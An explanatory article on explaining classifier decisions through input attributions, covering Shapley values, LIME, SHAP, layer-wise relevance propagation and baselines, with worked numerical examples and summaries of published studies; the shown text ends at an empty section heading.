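# Explaining classifiers with pixels, words or engineered variables: sparse attribution and the choice of input variables

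## What it means to explain a classifier's decision through its inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, photographs by the object they show, or loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Mathematically, it is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a numerical score for a class, and the decision follows from the score. Explaining a decision through its inputs means dividing that score among parts of the input. Each part gets a number, called an attribution, for how far it pushed the score up or down. Dozens of methods compute attributions, and all of them require someone to choose the parts first.

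The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example of a classifier applied to a film review that calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music. The classifier's inputs are six numbers computed from the text, rather than the words themselves. They include the count of words on a positive list (3), the count of words on a negative list (2), and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19). Each number has a weight, such as 2.5 for the positive count and −5.0 for the negative one. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the products and a constant of 0.1 to get a score of 0.833. A final function converts the score into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Because this is above one half, the classifier labels the review "positive".

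The arithmetic doubles as an explanation. Negative words contributed −10.0, positive words +7.5, and everything else the remaining 3.33.

The six numbers are input variables, which are the quantities that describe an input. They are also engineered variables, because a person designed them. A unit is whatever receives one score in an explanation, either a single input variable or a group of them. Granularity is how fine or coarse the units are.

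### One decision, three descriptions

If a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, had judged the same review, it would have read tokens, which are often only parts of words. "Hokey" might have been split into "hok" and "ey". We could then describe what the transformer responded to in at least three ways.

Scores for word pieces show which of the model's inputs affected its output. This can be useful in Turkish, which often puts negation inside the verb (*gelmedi*, "did not come", carries it in the syllable *-me-*). In the heatmaps of *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026), the pieces that carry negation get strong scores of their own. A single score for the whole word could not separate "not" from "come". English pieces are often less helpful, because readers can't judge whether a fragment like "hok" is negative.

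Scores for whole words let a reader see which words on the page mattered. The transformer works with pieces of words, so a word's score has to be computed from the scores of its pieces. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the pieces' scores, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest. If the two pieces of "hokey" scored −2 and +0.5, the word would score −1.5 by the first method and +0.5 by the second.

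The third description is the number of negative words. An explanation in these terms shows how much the amount of negative vocabulary mattered, regardless of which words supplied it. The textbook classifier takes this count as an input, so swapping "hokey" for another word on the negative list would change nothing. Explaining the transformer this way requires an extra rule for which words to remove, and what to put in their place, when the count goes from two to zero.

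The number of negative words can also show something that individual word scores obscure. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), DistilBERT, a small transformer, labels "a bad movie" negative with a confidence of 0.9981, and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" with 0.9984. Going from one negative word to four hardly changes the confidence. Probabilities are compressed near 1, but even in log-odds the change is only from about 6.3 to 6.4. Each of the four words gets a lower score than it would alone, so someone who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that "bad" is a weak signal for this model.

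Tables of personal data raise the same issue, even though their variables seem ready-made. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier and an explanation method fixed and changed only how the data recorded age. When age was recorded in years, it was the most important variable in one person's explanation, with a weight of 0.99. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width, its weight fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place. Both explanations were consistent with the classifier's prediction for that person. A lender worried about an age discrimination claim would prefer the second, because it makes age look less important.

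### Units a person can make sense of

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". It defines an explanation as the collection of features in that domain that contributed to the decision for a given example. Images (arrays of pixels) and texts (sequences of words) are interpretable because people can look at them or read them. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, are not interpretable, and neither are undocumented inputs, such as sequences of unknown symbols.

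Under this definition, a domain can be interpretable even when its smallest items are not. A person can make sense of a photograph, but hardly of the pixel in row 40, column 112. The definition also doesn't specify how fine-grained an explanation should be. Montavon and colleagues accept explanations that highlight regions of an image, single pixels, or even the separate colour components of each pixel. Word pieces are an awkward case because a person can read them as text, but many of them mean nothing in isolation.

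### Scores that add up

Many methods require the scores to account for the whole prediction. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, call a set of scores $R_p$, one for each pixel $p$, a decomposition if

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

For a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$, one decomposition is obvious: give each variable the term it puts into the sum, $R_p = w_p x_p$. This is how the negative words in the textbook review came to −5.0 × 2 = −10.0. (The constant of 0.1 belongs to no variable and stays outside.)

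Sensitivity analysis instead scores a variable by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it, which in the linear case gives $w_p^2$ regardless of what the input contains. One of the six textbook variables records whether the review has an exclamation mark. The review has none, so the decomposition gives that variable zero, while sensitivity analysis gives it 2.0² = 4, the third-highest score of the six. Samek and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a scooter, where sensitivity analysis marks stretches of empty street. Placing motorbike-like shapes there would raise the classifier's score, but the empty street is not evidence of a scooter.

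Requiring the inputs' contributions to add up to the classifier's score is a weak constraint on its own, because giving the entire score to the top-left pixel satisfies it. Samek and colleagues accept that a good decomposition needs further criteria. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score among the inputs by passing it back through the network one layer at a time.

### What it means for a unit to be absent

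A decomposition explains why the function's value differs from zero, which raises the question of which input would give zero. People assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) start from this idea in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. An image classifier needs a complete image, so a pixel can't simply be left out. The analyst therefore supplies a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absence, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

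In the linear case each variable now gets $w_p(x_p - x'_p)$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the variable's average as the baseline $x'_p$. If the average review contained two negative words, the two in the textbook review would score 0 instead of −10. The classifier and the review are unchanged, but the −10 was measured against a text with no negative words, while the 0 is measured against an average review.

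It is easy to choose a bad baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as an input. With a baseline of zero, a patient's blood sugar of zero would get no score, although it would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline gives no score to the black parts of a killer whale. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline has to be a value the input could really take, so a missing input looks identical to one that is present with that value. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

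A variable's attribution can depend on the baseline, even in a function of two variables. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Each variable gets ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second variable gets the full 1 if the baseline is (1, 0), because it is the only variable whose value differs between the baseline and the input.

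The baseline has to suit the unit it replaces, because removing a word is a different operation from removing a patch of an image. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single decision, removes a word by setting its count to zero, and removes a superpixel (a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) by filling it with an average of nearby pixels. An interpretable representation is a description in units people understand, together with a rule like these for turning it back into input the model can process.

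### The Shapley value, and "not bad"

Another difficulty is that a unit's effect can depend on which other units are present. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) discuss a real film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" carries no sentiment on its own, but it matters a great deal next to "heartwarming", so the credit due to it depends on whether one adds it before or after "heartwarming".

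The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging. Add the units one at a time, note how much the score changes when unit $i$ arrives, and take the mean over every possible order. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ units and $v(S)$ is the score when only the units in $S$ are present, the value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

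The bracket is the change from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

For the review "not bad", a classifier might give 0 to no words, −1 to "not" alone, −3 to "bad" alone and +2 to both. The two words can be ordered in two ways, each with weight ½.

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | +3 |
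| "bad", then "not" | +5 | −3 |
| Average | +2 | 0 |

"Not" gets +2 and "bad" gets 0. If the phrase is a single unit, there is only one order, with one step from 0 to +2, so the phrase gets +2.

"Bad" gets a Shapley value of zero, even though it is the only word in the phrase with a sentiment of its own. The classifier still uses the word, since deleting it lowers the score from +2 to −1. The two words together score +2, which is 6 points more than the sum of their separate scores, −4. This surplus is an interaction, an effect that belongs to neither word alone, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. "Not" therefore gets −1 + 3 = +2, and "bad" gets −3 + 3 = 0.

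The numbers in the example above are made up, but negation does behave this way. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, converted human judgments of words and phrases into scores from −1 to 1. Putting a negator before a negative word raised its score by 0.791 on average, and putting one before a positive word lowered it by 0.926, so no fixed score for "not" could be right in both cases. Trained models show reversals too. In the film-review experiment in *Joint Shapley values* (2021), "disappointed" has a negative score, but "won't" and "disappointed" together have a positive one.

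Both answers about "not bad" are therefore calculated correctly. The word scores measure how much each word adds on average as the phrase is built up, and the phrase score measures how much the phrase adds to an empty review. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat granularity as part of the problem's definition. They hold that scores for pixels, superpixels, tokens, words and domain variables are not directly comparable unless a study states how it grouped one into another.

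People sometimes defend Shapley values as the only scores that meet a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving interchangeable units equal scores. The theorem is sound, but it takes the units and the function $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how much the scores depend on $v$ even when the units are fixed. They trained a diabetes model that used only three of its ten variables, and one common way of defining absence still gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

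Calculating exact values requires scoring every subset of units. There are four subsets of two words but over a million of 20, so anyone who wants exact values has a reason to prefer coarse units, whether or not they explain the decision better.

Researchers have defended five choices of which units to score. The first is the model's own inputs, its pixels or tokens, because the model computed with them. The second is words, sentences or image regions that people choose, because an explanation is for its reader. The third is another vocabulary, such as frequencies or concepts, for cases where the evidence is hard to see in the raw input. The fourth is units derived from how inputs interact in the model, so that "not bad" is one unit only if the model handles it as one. The fifth is a few variables, with the rest left out, because readers can't take in ten thousand scores.

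## The case for scoring the model's own inputs

The main argument for scoring the model's own inputs is that an analyst doesn't have to guess beforehand where the evidence lies. A classifier computes its output only from pixels or tokens, so if it recognises boats partly by the water around them, that dependence runs through the water's pixels, whether or not anyone thought of water as a unit. Supporters add that the scores can account for the whole prediction, and that an analyst can add fine scores into coarser units afterwards but can't split a coarse score into finer ones.

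Samek and colleagues score the pixels of photographs from 20 categories, then sum the scores inside and outside a box that marks the object. The totals show how much the classifier relied on the surroundings, which was little for aeroplanes and sheep but much more for chairs and sofas. The same pixel scores could also be summed over any other division of the picture, although a region's total need not equal the score it would get if treated as a single unit from the start.

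### Passing the score back, layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces scores of this kind. A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds the products and usually a constant called a bias, and in many networks outputs zero if the result is negative. Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the amount that neuron $i$ puts into neuron $j$. LRP starts from the prediction and works backwards. Whatever share $R_j$ of the prediction has reached neuron $j$, the method divides among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they put in:

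$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

For each neuron $j$, the fractions add up to 1, so the neuron passes on exactly what it received. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, and the input scores add up to $f(x)$.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and no biases. One hidden neuron computes $a = x_1 + x_2 = 3$, another computes $b = x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and the output is $f = a + 3b = 6$. Each neuron contributes 3 to the output.

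| Hidden neuron | Share of the output | Passed to $x_1$ | Passed to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 2 + 1$ | 3 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 |
| $b = 2 - 1$ | 3 | 2/1 × 3 = 6 | −1/1 × 3 = −3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The scores 8 and −2 add up to 6. This network is small enough that we can check them by multiplying out. This gives $f = (x_1 + x_2) + 3(x_1 - x_2) = 4x_1 - 2x_2$, and the two terms are 8 and −2.

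Neuron $b$ also shows a weakness of the rule. Its inputs nearly cancel, so the fractions are large. If $x_2$ were 1.99, they would be 200 and −199, and tiny changes in the input would change the scores greatly. Practitioners therefore add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the size of the fractions but absorbs a little of the score.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Dividing in proportion to $z_{ij}$ looks natural, but so far it is only a recipe. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived rules of this type from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line. Choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input similar to $x$ for which the output is zero, such as the same photograph with the building blurred out. Then

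$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p),$$

and each term is one pixel's score: how far the pixel is from its value at the root point, times the slope of the function there.

A single Taylor expansion of a whole network works badly. Finding a nearby root point takes a slow search that can fail, and the approximation drops every term that involves several pixels at once. In a test on a network that looks for handwritten digits, a large fraction of the prediction was missing from the scores. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each neuron separately, using a formula to find the root point, and chains the results from the output back to the pixels.

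Someone still has to choose the root points, and the choice can change the sign of a score. For neuron $b = x_1 - x_2$ in the example, a root point of (0, 0) gives terms of 2 and −1, the proportions in the table. Montavon and colleagues use a different root point for inputs that can't be negative. They reduce only the inputs that raise the neuron until it reaches zero. Here that point is (1, 1), and the terms become 1 and 0. All of $b$'s share now goes to $x_1$, and the final scores are 5 and 1 instead of 8 and −2. Both pairs add up to 6, but $x_2$ counts against the decision with the first root point and for it with the second.

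The positive version assumes that the output measures how much of an object is present and that no pixel can count against it. This is reasonable for a detector of handwritten zeros but less so for a classifier of film reviews, where praise and complaints change the output in opposite directions. Because pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, the researchers derive another rule for them. Samek and colleagues accept that no single rule suits every model and dataset. They recommend one popular setting partly because its heatmaps look good and sharp, which is a weak reason because a sharp heatmap can misrepresent the model as easily as a blurred one.

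### From coordinates to words

In an early application to text, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, used LRP on networks that sort internet newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The networks read each word as an embedding of 300 numbers. A post of 400 words therefore arrives as 120,000 numbers, and LRP scores all of them. Nobody can interpret the 212th coordinate of "orbit", so the researchers added up the scores of each word's coordinates:

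$$R_t = \sum_i R_{i,t},$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the score of coordinate $i$ of word $t$. If a word had just three coordinates, with scores of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, the word would get 0.7.

Summing the coordinate scores into one score per word preserves the total but loses detail. To measure the loss, the researchers summarized each post by weighting its embeddings with the scores, then used a simple classifier to predict the topic from the summaries. For their best network, the classifier was right 80.8% of the time when each coordinate kept its own score, and 78.5% when all the coordinates of a word shared the word's total. So even the simplest word score groups the network's inputs for the reader's benefit, with a small loss of detail.

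They compared three convolutional networks, which processed one, two or three consecutive words at a time, with a linear classifier that used only word frequencies. The networks' accuracies were 79.79%, 80.19% and 79.75%, almost identical to the linear classifier's 80.10%. The explanations were very different. For posts about space, the best network's highest-scoring words included "spacecraft" and "orbit". The linear classifier gave high scores to first names such as "henry", because 79.1% of that name's 201 occurrences in the training data were in posts about space.

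The researchers concluded that the network was the more explainable of the two. But the score for "henry" also supports scoring a model's own inputs, because someone who listed meaningful concepts in advance would probably not have included the first names of frequent posters, and would have missed the shortcut.

To test the scores, they took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, deleted up to 50 words from each by setting their embeddings to zero, and had the networks classify the posts again. For posts a network had first classified correctly, deleting the words with the highest LRP scores lowered accuracy faster than deleting words at random or by their sensitivity analysis scores. For posts it had first classified wrongly, deleting the words that LRP scored most strongly against the correct topic raised accuracy the most. Sensitivity analysis could not find such words because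 its scores are squares, which are never negative. Its lowest scores went to words that made no difference to the classification, and deleting them raised accuracy less than deleting words at random.

This is good evidence that the signs of LRP scores are meaningful. It doesn't show that LRP beats other decompositions, because sensitivity analysis was not meant to be one. The test also slightly favours LRP, because it deletes a word by setting its embedding to zero, the root point behind the proportional rule.

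### Transformers

The proportional rule doesn't cover every operation in a transformer. In its attention layers, the network computes a weight for each pair of tokens and uses the weights to mix information from one token into another. Both the weights and the information depend on the input, so the network multiplies two quantities that each deserve some credit. The weights also pass through softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.

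An earlier adaptation, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns them no score. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) assigns half of a product's score to each factor, which is also the factor's Shapley value with a baseline of zero. Softmax returns $1/N$ for each of its $N$ inputs even when they are all zero, and that output can't be attributed to any input. AttnLRP therefore leaves part of the score with a constant inside the softmax.

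The researchers tested this on LLaMa 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it classified film reviews. They replaced tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the highest-scoring token and once from the lowest, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output. A larger gap means the scores rank the tokens better. The gap was 2.50 for AttnLRP and 1.72 for CP-LRP. It was 1.23 for integrated gradients, which adds up the output's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the input, and about zero for random scores.

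AttnLRP also needs only about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, the step that computes slopes during training. Methods that remove tokens need at least one run of the model per token, and exact Shapley values need one for every subset of tokens. For a long text, a propagation method may be the only practical way to score every token.

In the same tests, the score depended heavily on the choice of rule. On an image transformer, CP-LRP's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues changed its rule for ordinary linear layers to one that suppresses noise. Adding the new treatment of attention raised it only to 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues list adjusting the noise-suppressing rule's parameter among the open problems.

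Later comparisons are less one-sided. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used 29,000 samples in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so the right evidence is known to be the verb's subject. On a small Llama 3 model, the subject was among AttnLRP's two highest-scoring tokens in 88.4% of cases, against 69.0% for LRP with constant attention weights and 24.1% for random scores. On a small GPT-2 model, AttnLRP's figure was only 70.5%, against 86.7% for ALTI-Logit, a decomposition that doesn't trace scores back through the network's feed-forward blocks. The two model families have similar components, and the researchers could not explain the reversal.

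*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a more basic problem with splitting products in half. The attributions depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the last input gets 12 and the others 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first input gets 12 and the others 6 each.

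Splitting the three-way product in a single step would give each input 8 in either case, so the fault lies in applying the rule to pairs. A defender could also say that LRP explains a particular network, including the order in which it calculates. That position is coherent, but it means that two programs that always make the same decisions can get different explanations.

You et al. also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one token is removed. On BERT, an older transformer, CP-LRP matched these scores more closely than AttnLRP, but AttnLRP did better on tests that remove many tokens in sequence. Which method looks more faithful therefore depends on whether the test removes a single token or many in sequence.

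*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to make LRP work on any architecture by running it on the record of calculations that standard software already keeps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's token scores while a model is writing, to reduce false statements. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores a model's internal parts, integrated gradients did slightly better than AttnLRP on all ten tasks when those parts were attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

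### Where zero is

Scoring the model's own inputs seems to require some outside choices, such as the choice of root points. Supporters sometimes suggest that it requires none, because the model has already fixed the units, but a simpler experiment gives even more reason to doubt this.

Suppose a classifier with one pixel computes $f(x) = x$, where white is 1 and black is 0. A white pixel contributes 1. If the images are instead stored on a scale from −1 to 0, so that $x' = x - 1$, adding a bias of 1 gives $f = x' + 1$ and leaves the output for every image unchanged. But white is now 0, so a white pixel contributes 0 and the bias contributes the whole output of 1.

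In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to images of handwritten digits and adjusted the biases of a digit-recognition network to cancel it. The original and adjusted networks differed only in their biases and made the same predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%. But the heatmaps from LRP changed, as did those from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. When the researchers shifted the images by a faint drawing of a cat instead of a constant, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it, the explanation of the network's digit prediction showed a cat.

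One reply is to share the bias among the inputs, as Arras and colleagues did in their newsgroup networks. This fixes the one-pixel example but not the general case. If two white pixels have weights of 3 and 1, they contribute 3 and 1 on the original scale. On the shifted scale they contribute nothing and the bias is 4, so sharing the bias equally would give each pixel 2.

Choosing the reference more carefully works better. If integrated gradients uses a black image as its reference, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, a constant shift moves the reference along with the data and leaves the scores unchanged. The scores still change when the same picture of a cat is added to every image. PatternAttribution, a version of deep Taylor decomposition, was unaffected by either shift because it derives its root points from how the pixels vary across the data, and adding the same picture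 to every image doesn't change that variation. Normalising the data beforehand would also cancel these shifts. Kindermans and colleagues warn that other transformations could still distort explanations, and that the distortion is much harder to notice in text or sound than in an image where a cat appears on top of a digit.

The input shift shows that choosing the model's own inputs determines what gets a score but not what each input is compared with. It doesn't show that pixels are bad units, since the pixels were the same throughout. Scores for the model's own inputs also don't always account for the whole prediction. With LRP, the token scores add up to exactly the model's output only if all biases are zero, as Arras and colleagues note in their study of verb agreement. Otherwise, part of the output is assigned to the biases, which belong to no token.

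### What counts as an input

Even what counts as an input can be disputed. An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so one could defend either pixels or patches as its inputs. With text, a similar question arises about word order. A transformer by itself treats its tokens as an unordered set, so its designers supply a second signal that encodes each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers gave this signal no score. They prove that leaving it unscored breaks conservation in models that add it to the embeddings.

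They solve this by redefining the input as pairs of a token and its position, with rules for passing scores to both. They report better results than AttnLRP on text and images. But in the last step they add up only the positive parts of each token's score, so the displayed scores no longer sum to the prediction.

The question becomes harder when the classifier is a text generator. Suppose someone asks a language model to classify a review, and it writes, "The sentiment of this review is negative." When it produces "negative", its input consists of the request, the review and the six words it has just written. A method that scores all the model's inputs will give some credit to those six words.

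Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for a common misreading of such scores, which is to treat the credit given to the model's own earlier output as an answer to a question about the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact. The scores for the invented word fall mostly on the words just before it in the summary, and the engineer concludes that the source document had nothing to do with it. That doesn't follow, because the scores only show what helped the model predict the next token, and those preceding words may have come from the document.

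Nguyen applied integrated gradients to short answers that a language model gave to 120 factual questions. On average, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the standing instructions 10%, and formatting tokens, many of which carry no content, 36%. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and scored only the prompt, on average only 56% of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same.

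Nguyen stresses that scores for earlier output correctly explain the next token. The proposed remedy is an "attribution contract", which states which number the scores explain, which output it belongs to, how the model generates its output, what stays fixed, and which parts of the input may receive a score. A simpler option for classification is to require the model to give its label as the first token. Then there is no earlier output to receive a score, although the formatting tokens still can.

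In the same experiments, the scores ranked tokens usefully even though they didn't add up correctly. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Scores from integrated gradients should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, but the median gap was 47% of that change, even with 200 steps along the path. Even so, deleting tokens in the order of their scores beat random deletion for 91% of the output tokens tested, and the size of the gap had little to do with how well a ranking performed. Someone who only wants to know which tokens mattered most can therefore tolerate the gap, but it is more of a problem for someone who plans to sum the scores into words or sentences, because whatever is missing from the token scores will also be missing from the totals.

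## The case for units that people choose

When a model predicts that a patient has flu, a doctor can use a short list of reasons: sneezing and headache count for flu, and the lack of fatigue counts against it. Few doctors could use scores for 300 coordinates of an embedding. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the flu example to argue that an explanation has to suit its reader. People have medical knowledge that a model's test accuracy doesn't capture, but they can only apply it to reasons they recognise. The variables in an explanation may therefore have to differ from the variables the model uses.

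One of their own classifiers is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. Its input is the average of the embeddings of the words in a product review, and no coordinate of that average corresponds to a particular word. But anyone can delete a word from the review, recompute the average and see how the forest's output changes. Words can therefore have scores even though the forest never receives them as separate inputs.

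Supporters of scoring the model's own inputs object that choosing units means guessing where the evidence lies. Choosing words is only a mild guess, because it settles how to divide the text but not which pieces matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test posts. The word scores for one post showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these misleading words did worse on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). After seeing up to six scored words per post, online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the second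 classifier as the better one, whereas newsgroup accuracy alone would have favoured the first.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test with image patches. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches had driven the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test compared patches only with no explanation, so it doesn't show that patches work better than pixels.

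### Switching units on and off

Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, both describe an input as a row of switches, one for each unit. The original input has every switch on, written $x' = (1, \dots, 1)$, and any other setting $z'$ has at least one zero. A function $h_x$ turns each setting back into something the classifier can read. For a five-word review in which no word repeats, the setting (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) becomes the review without its third word. Each input has its own function, because the third switch can stand for a different word in another review.

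Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set out what LIME's software does with a photograph if the user changes none of the settings:

1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the photograph into superpixels, typically around a hundred.
2. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies. For each copy it tosses a coin for every superpixel, and either keeps the superpixel or fills it with its own average colour.
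3. The classifier scores each copy.
4. LIME fits a linear model that predicts these scores from the switches, and highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The fit chooses the numbers $\phi_0, \phi_1, \dots$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Bigl( f(h_x(z_i)) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j z_{ij} \Bigr)^2,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ keeps superpixel $j$, and $\phi_j$ is that superpixel's score. The software also adds a small penalty for large coefficients, which makes little difference with this many copies. (LIME can limit how many units get a score at all.) The weight $\pi_i$ makes the fit local, by counting copies that resemble the original more heavily. With the default settings, it is about 0.98 for a copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden, 0.50 with half hidden, and 0.0015 with 99 out of 100 hidden.

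These weights can change the scores greatly. In the earlier "not bad" example, the outputs were 0 for no words, −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +2 for both. No linear model with one coefficient per word can match all four outputs, so the scores depend on which ones the fit weights most heavily.

| How the fit weights the four versions | Starting value $\phi_0$ | "Not" | "Bad" | Fitted score for "not bad" |
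|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | −1.5 | +2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Ignores the empty review | −6 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| SHAP's weights | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

If all versions of the review are weighted equally, each word's score is its Shapley value, but the fitted model gives the whole review +0.5, while the classifier gave it +2. A very local fit would give almost no weight to the empty review, the version least like the original. Both words would then get positive scores, because deleting either one from "not bad" lowers the classifier's output.

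Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as heuristic and prove that a different set always produces Shapley values. For $M$ units, a version that keeps $|z'|$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

SHAP's weight is infinite when all the units are present or all are absent, so the fit must match the classifier exactly in both cases. The scores then add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs in those two cases. With four units, a version that keeps one or three has a weight of 0.25, and a version that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. SHAP therefore weights nearly empty versions as heavily as nearly complete ones, while LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete ones.

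For tabular data, a common version of SHAP called KernelSHAP fills in a missing variable with values from other rows and averages the classifier's outputs.

Some of a classifier's behaviour can't be explained with a given set of variables, whatever weights the explanation assigns them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches of the image on and off can't reveal that the classifier is responding to the tint of the whole picture.

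### Words, phrases and whole examples

Software for explaining language models now lets users choose the units. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that can score tokens, words or sentences. The library scores words by default because word pieces and special tokens can be hard to interpret.

Captum, a library from Meta, lets users choose units more freely. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". It treats the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as five units and measures how each affects the probability that the model continues with golfing, hiking or cooking. For golfing, "Palm Coast" has the highest score (1.08), followed by "lawyer" (0.76). "Dave" and "His" have positive scores for golfing (0.47 and 0.22)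 and negative scores for cooking (−0.45 and −0.26), which suggests that the model associates these hobbies with gender. A user could also group the name with the pronoun, since they usually change together, and get one score for the pair.

Units can also be much larger than a sentence. In another test, Miglani and colleagues asked a language model to classify an enthusiastic film review, and included four short, correctly labelled reviews in the prompt as examples. They scored each example as one unit, using a prompt with no examples as the baseline. All four scores were negative, meaning that every example reduced the model's confidence in the right answer, "Positive". The largest reduction, −0.28, came from the only example with a positive label. These scores help a user decide which examples to keep, whereas token scores would have divided the examples' effects among dozens of words and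 punctuation marks.

People disagree about whether removing text is straightforward. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, consider text the easy case because a text classifier accepts inputs of any length, so a word can really be absent. Miglani and colleagues are more cautious. Altering only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a city that doesn't exist, and the model's response to such a sentence may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. They recommend replacing whole units with plausible alternatives, such as "Seattle" for the city and "doctor" for the occupation. Their caution seems right, because a classifier can accept a damaged sentence without processing it normally. But under their remedy, the city's score is measured relative to Seattle.

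### What a hidden patch leaves behind

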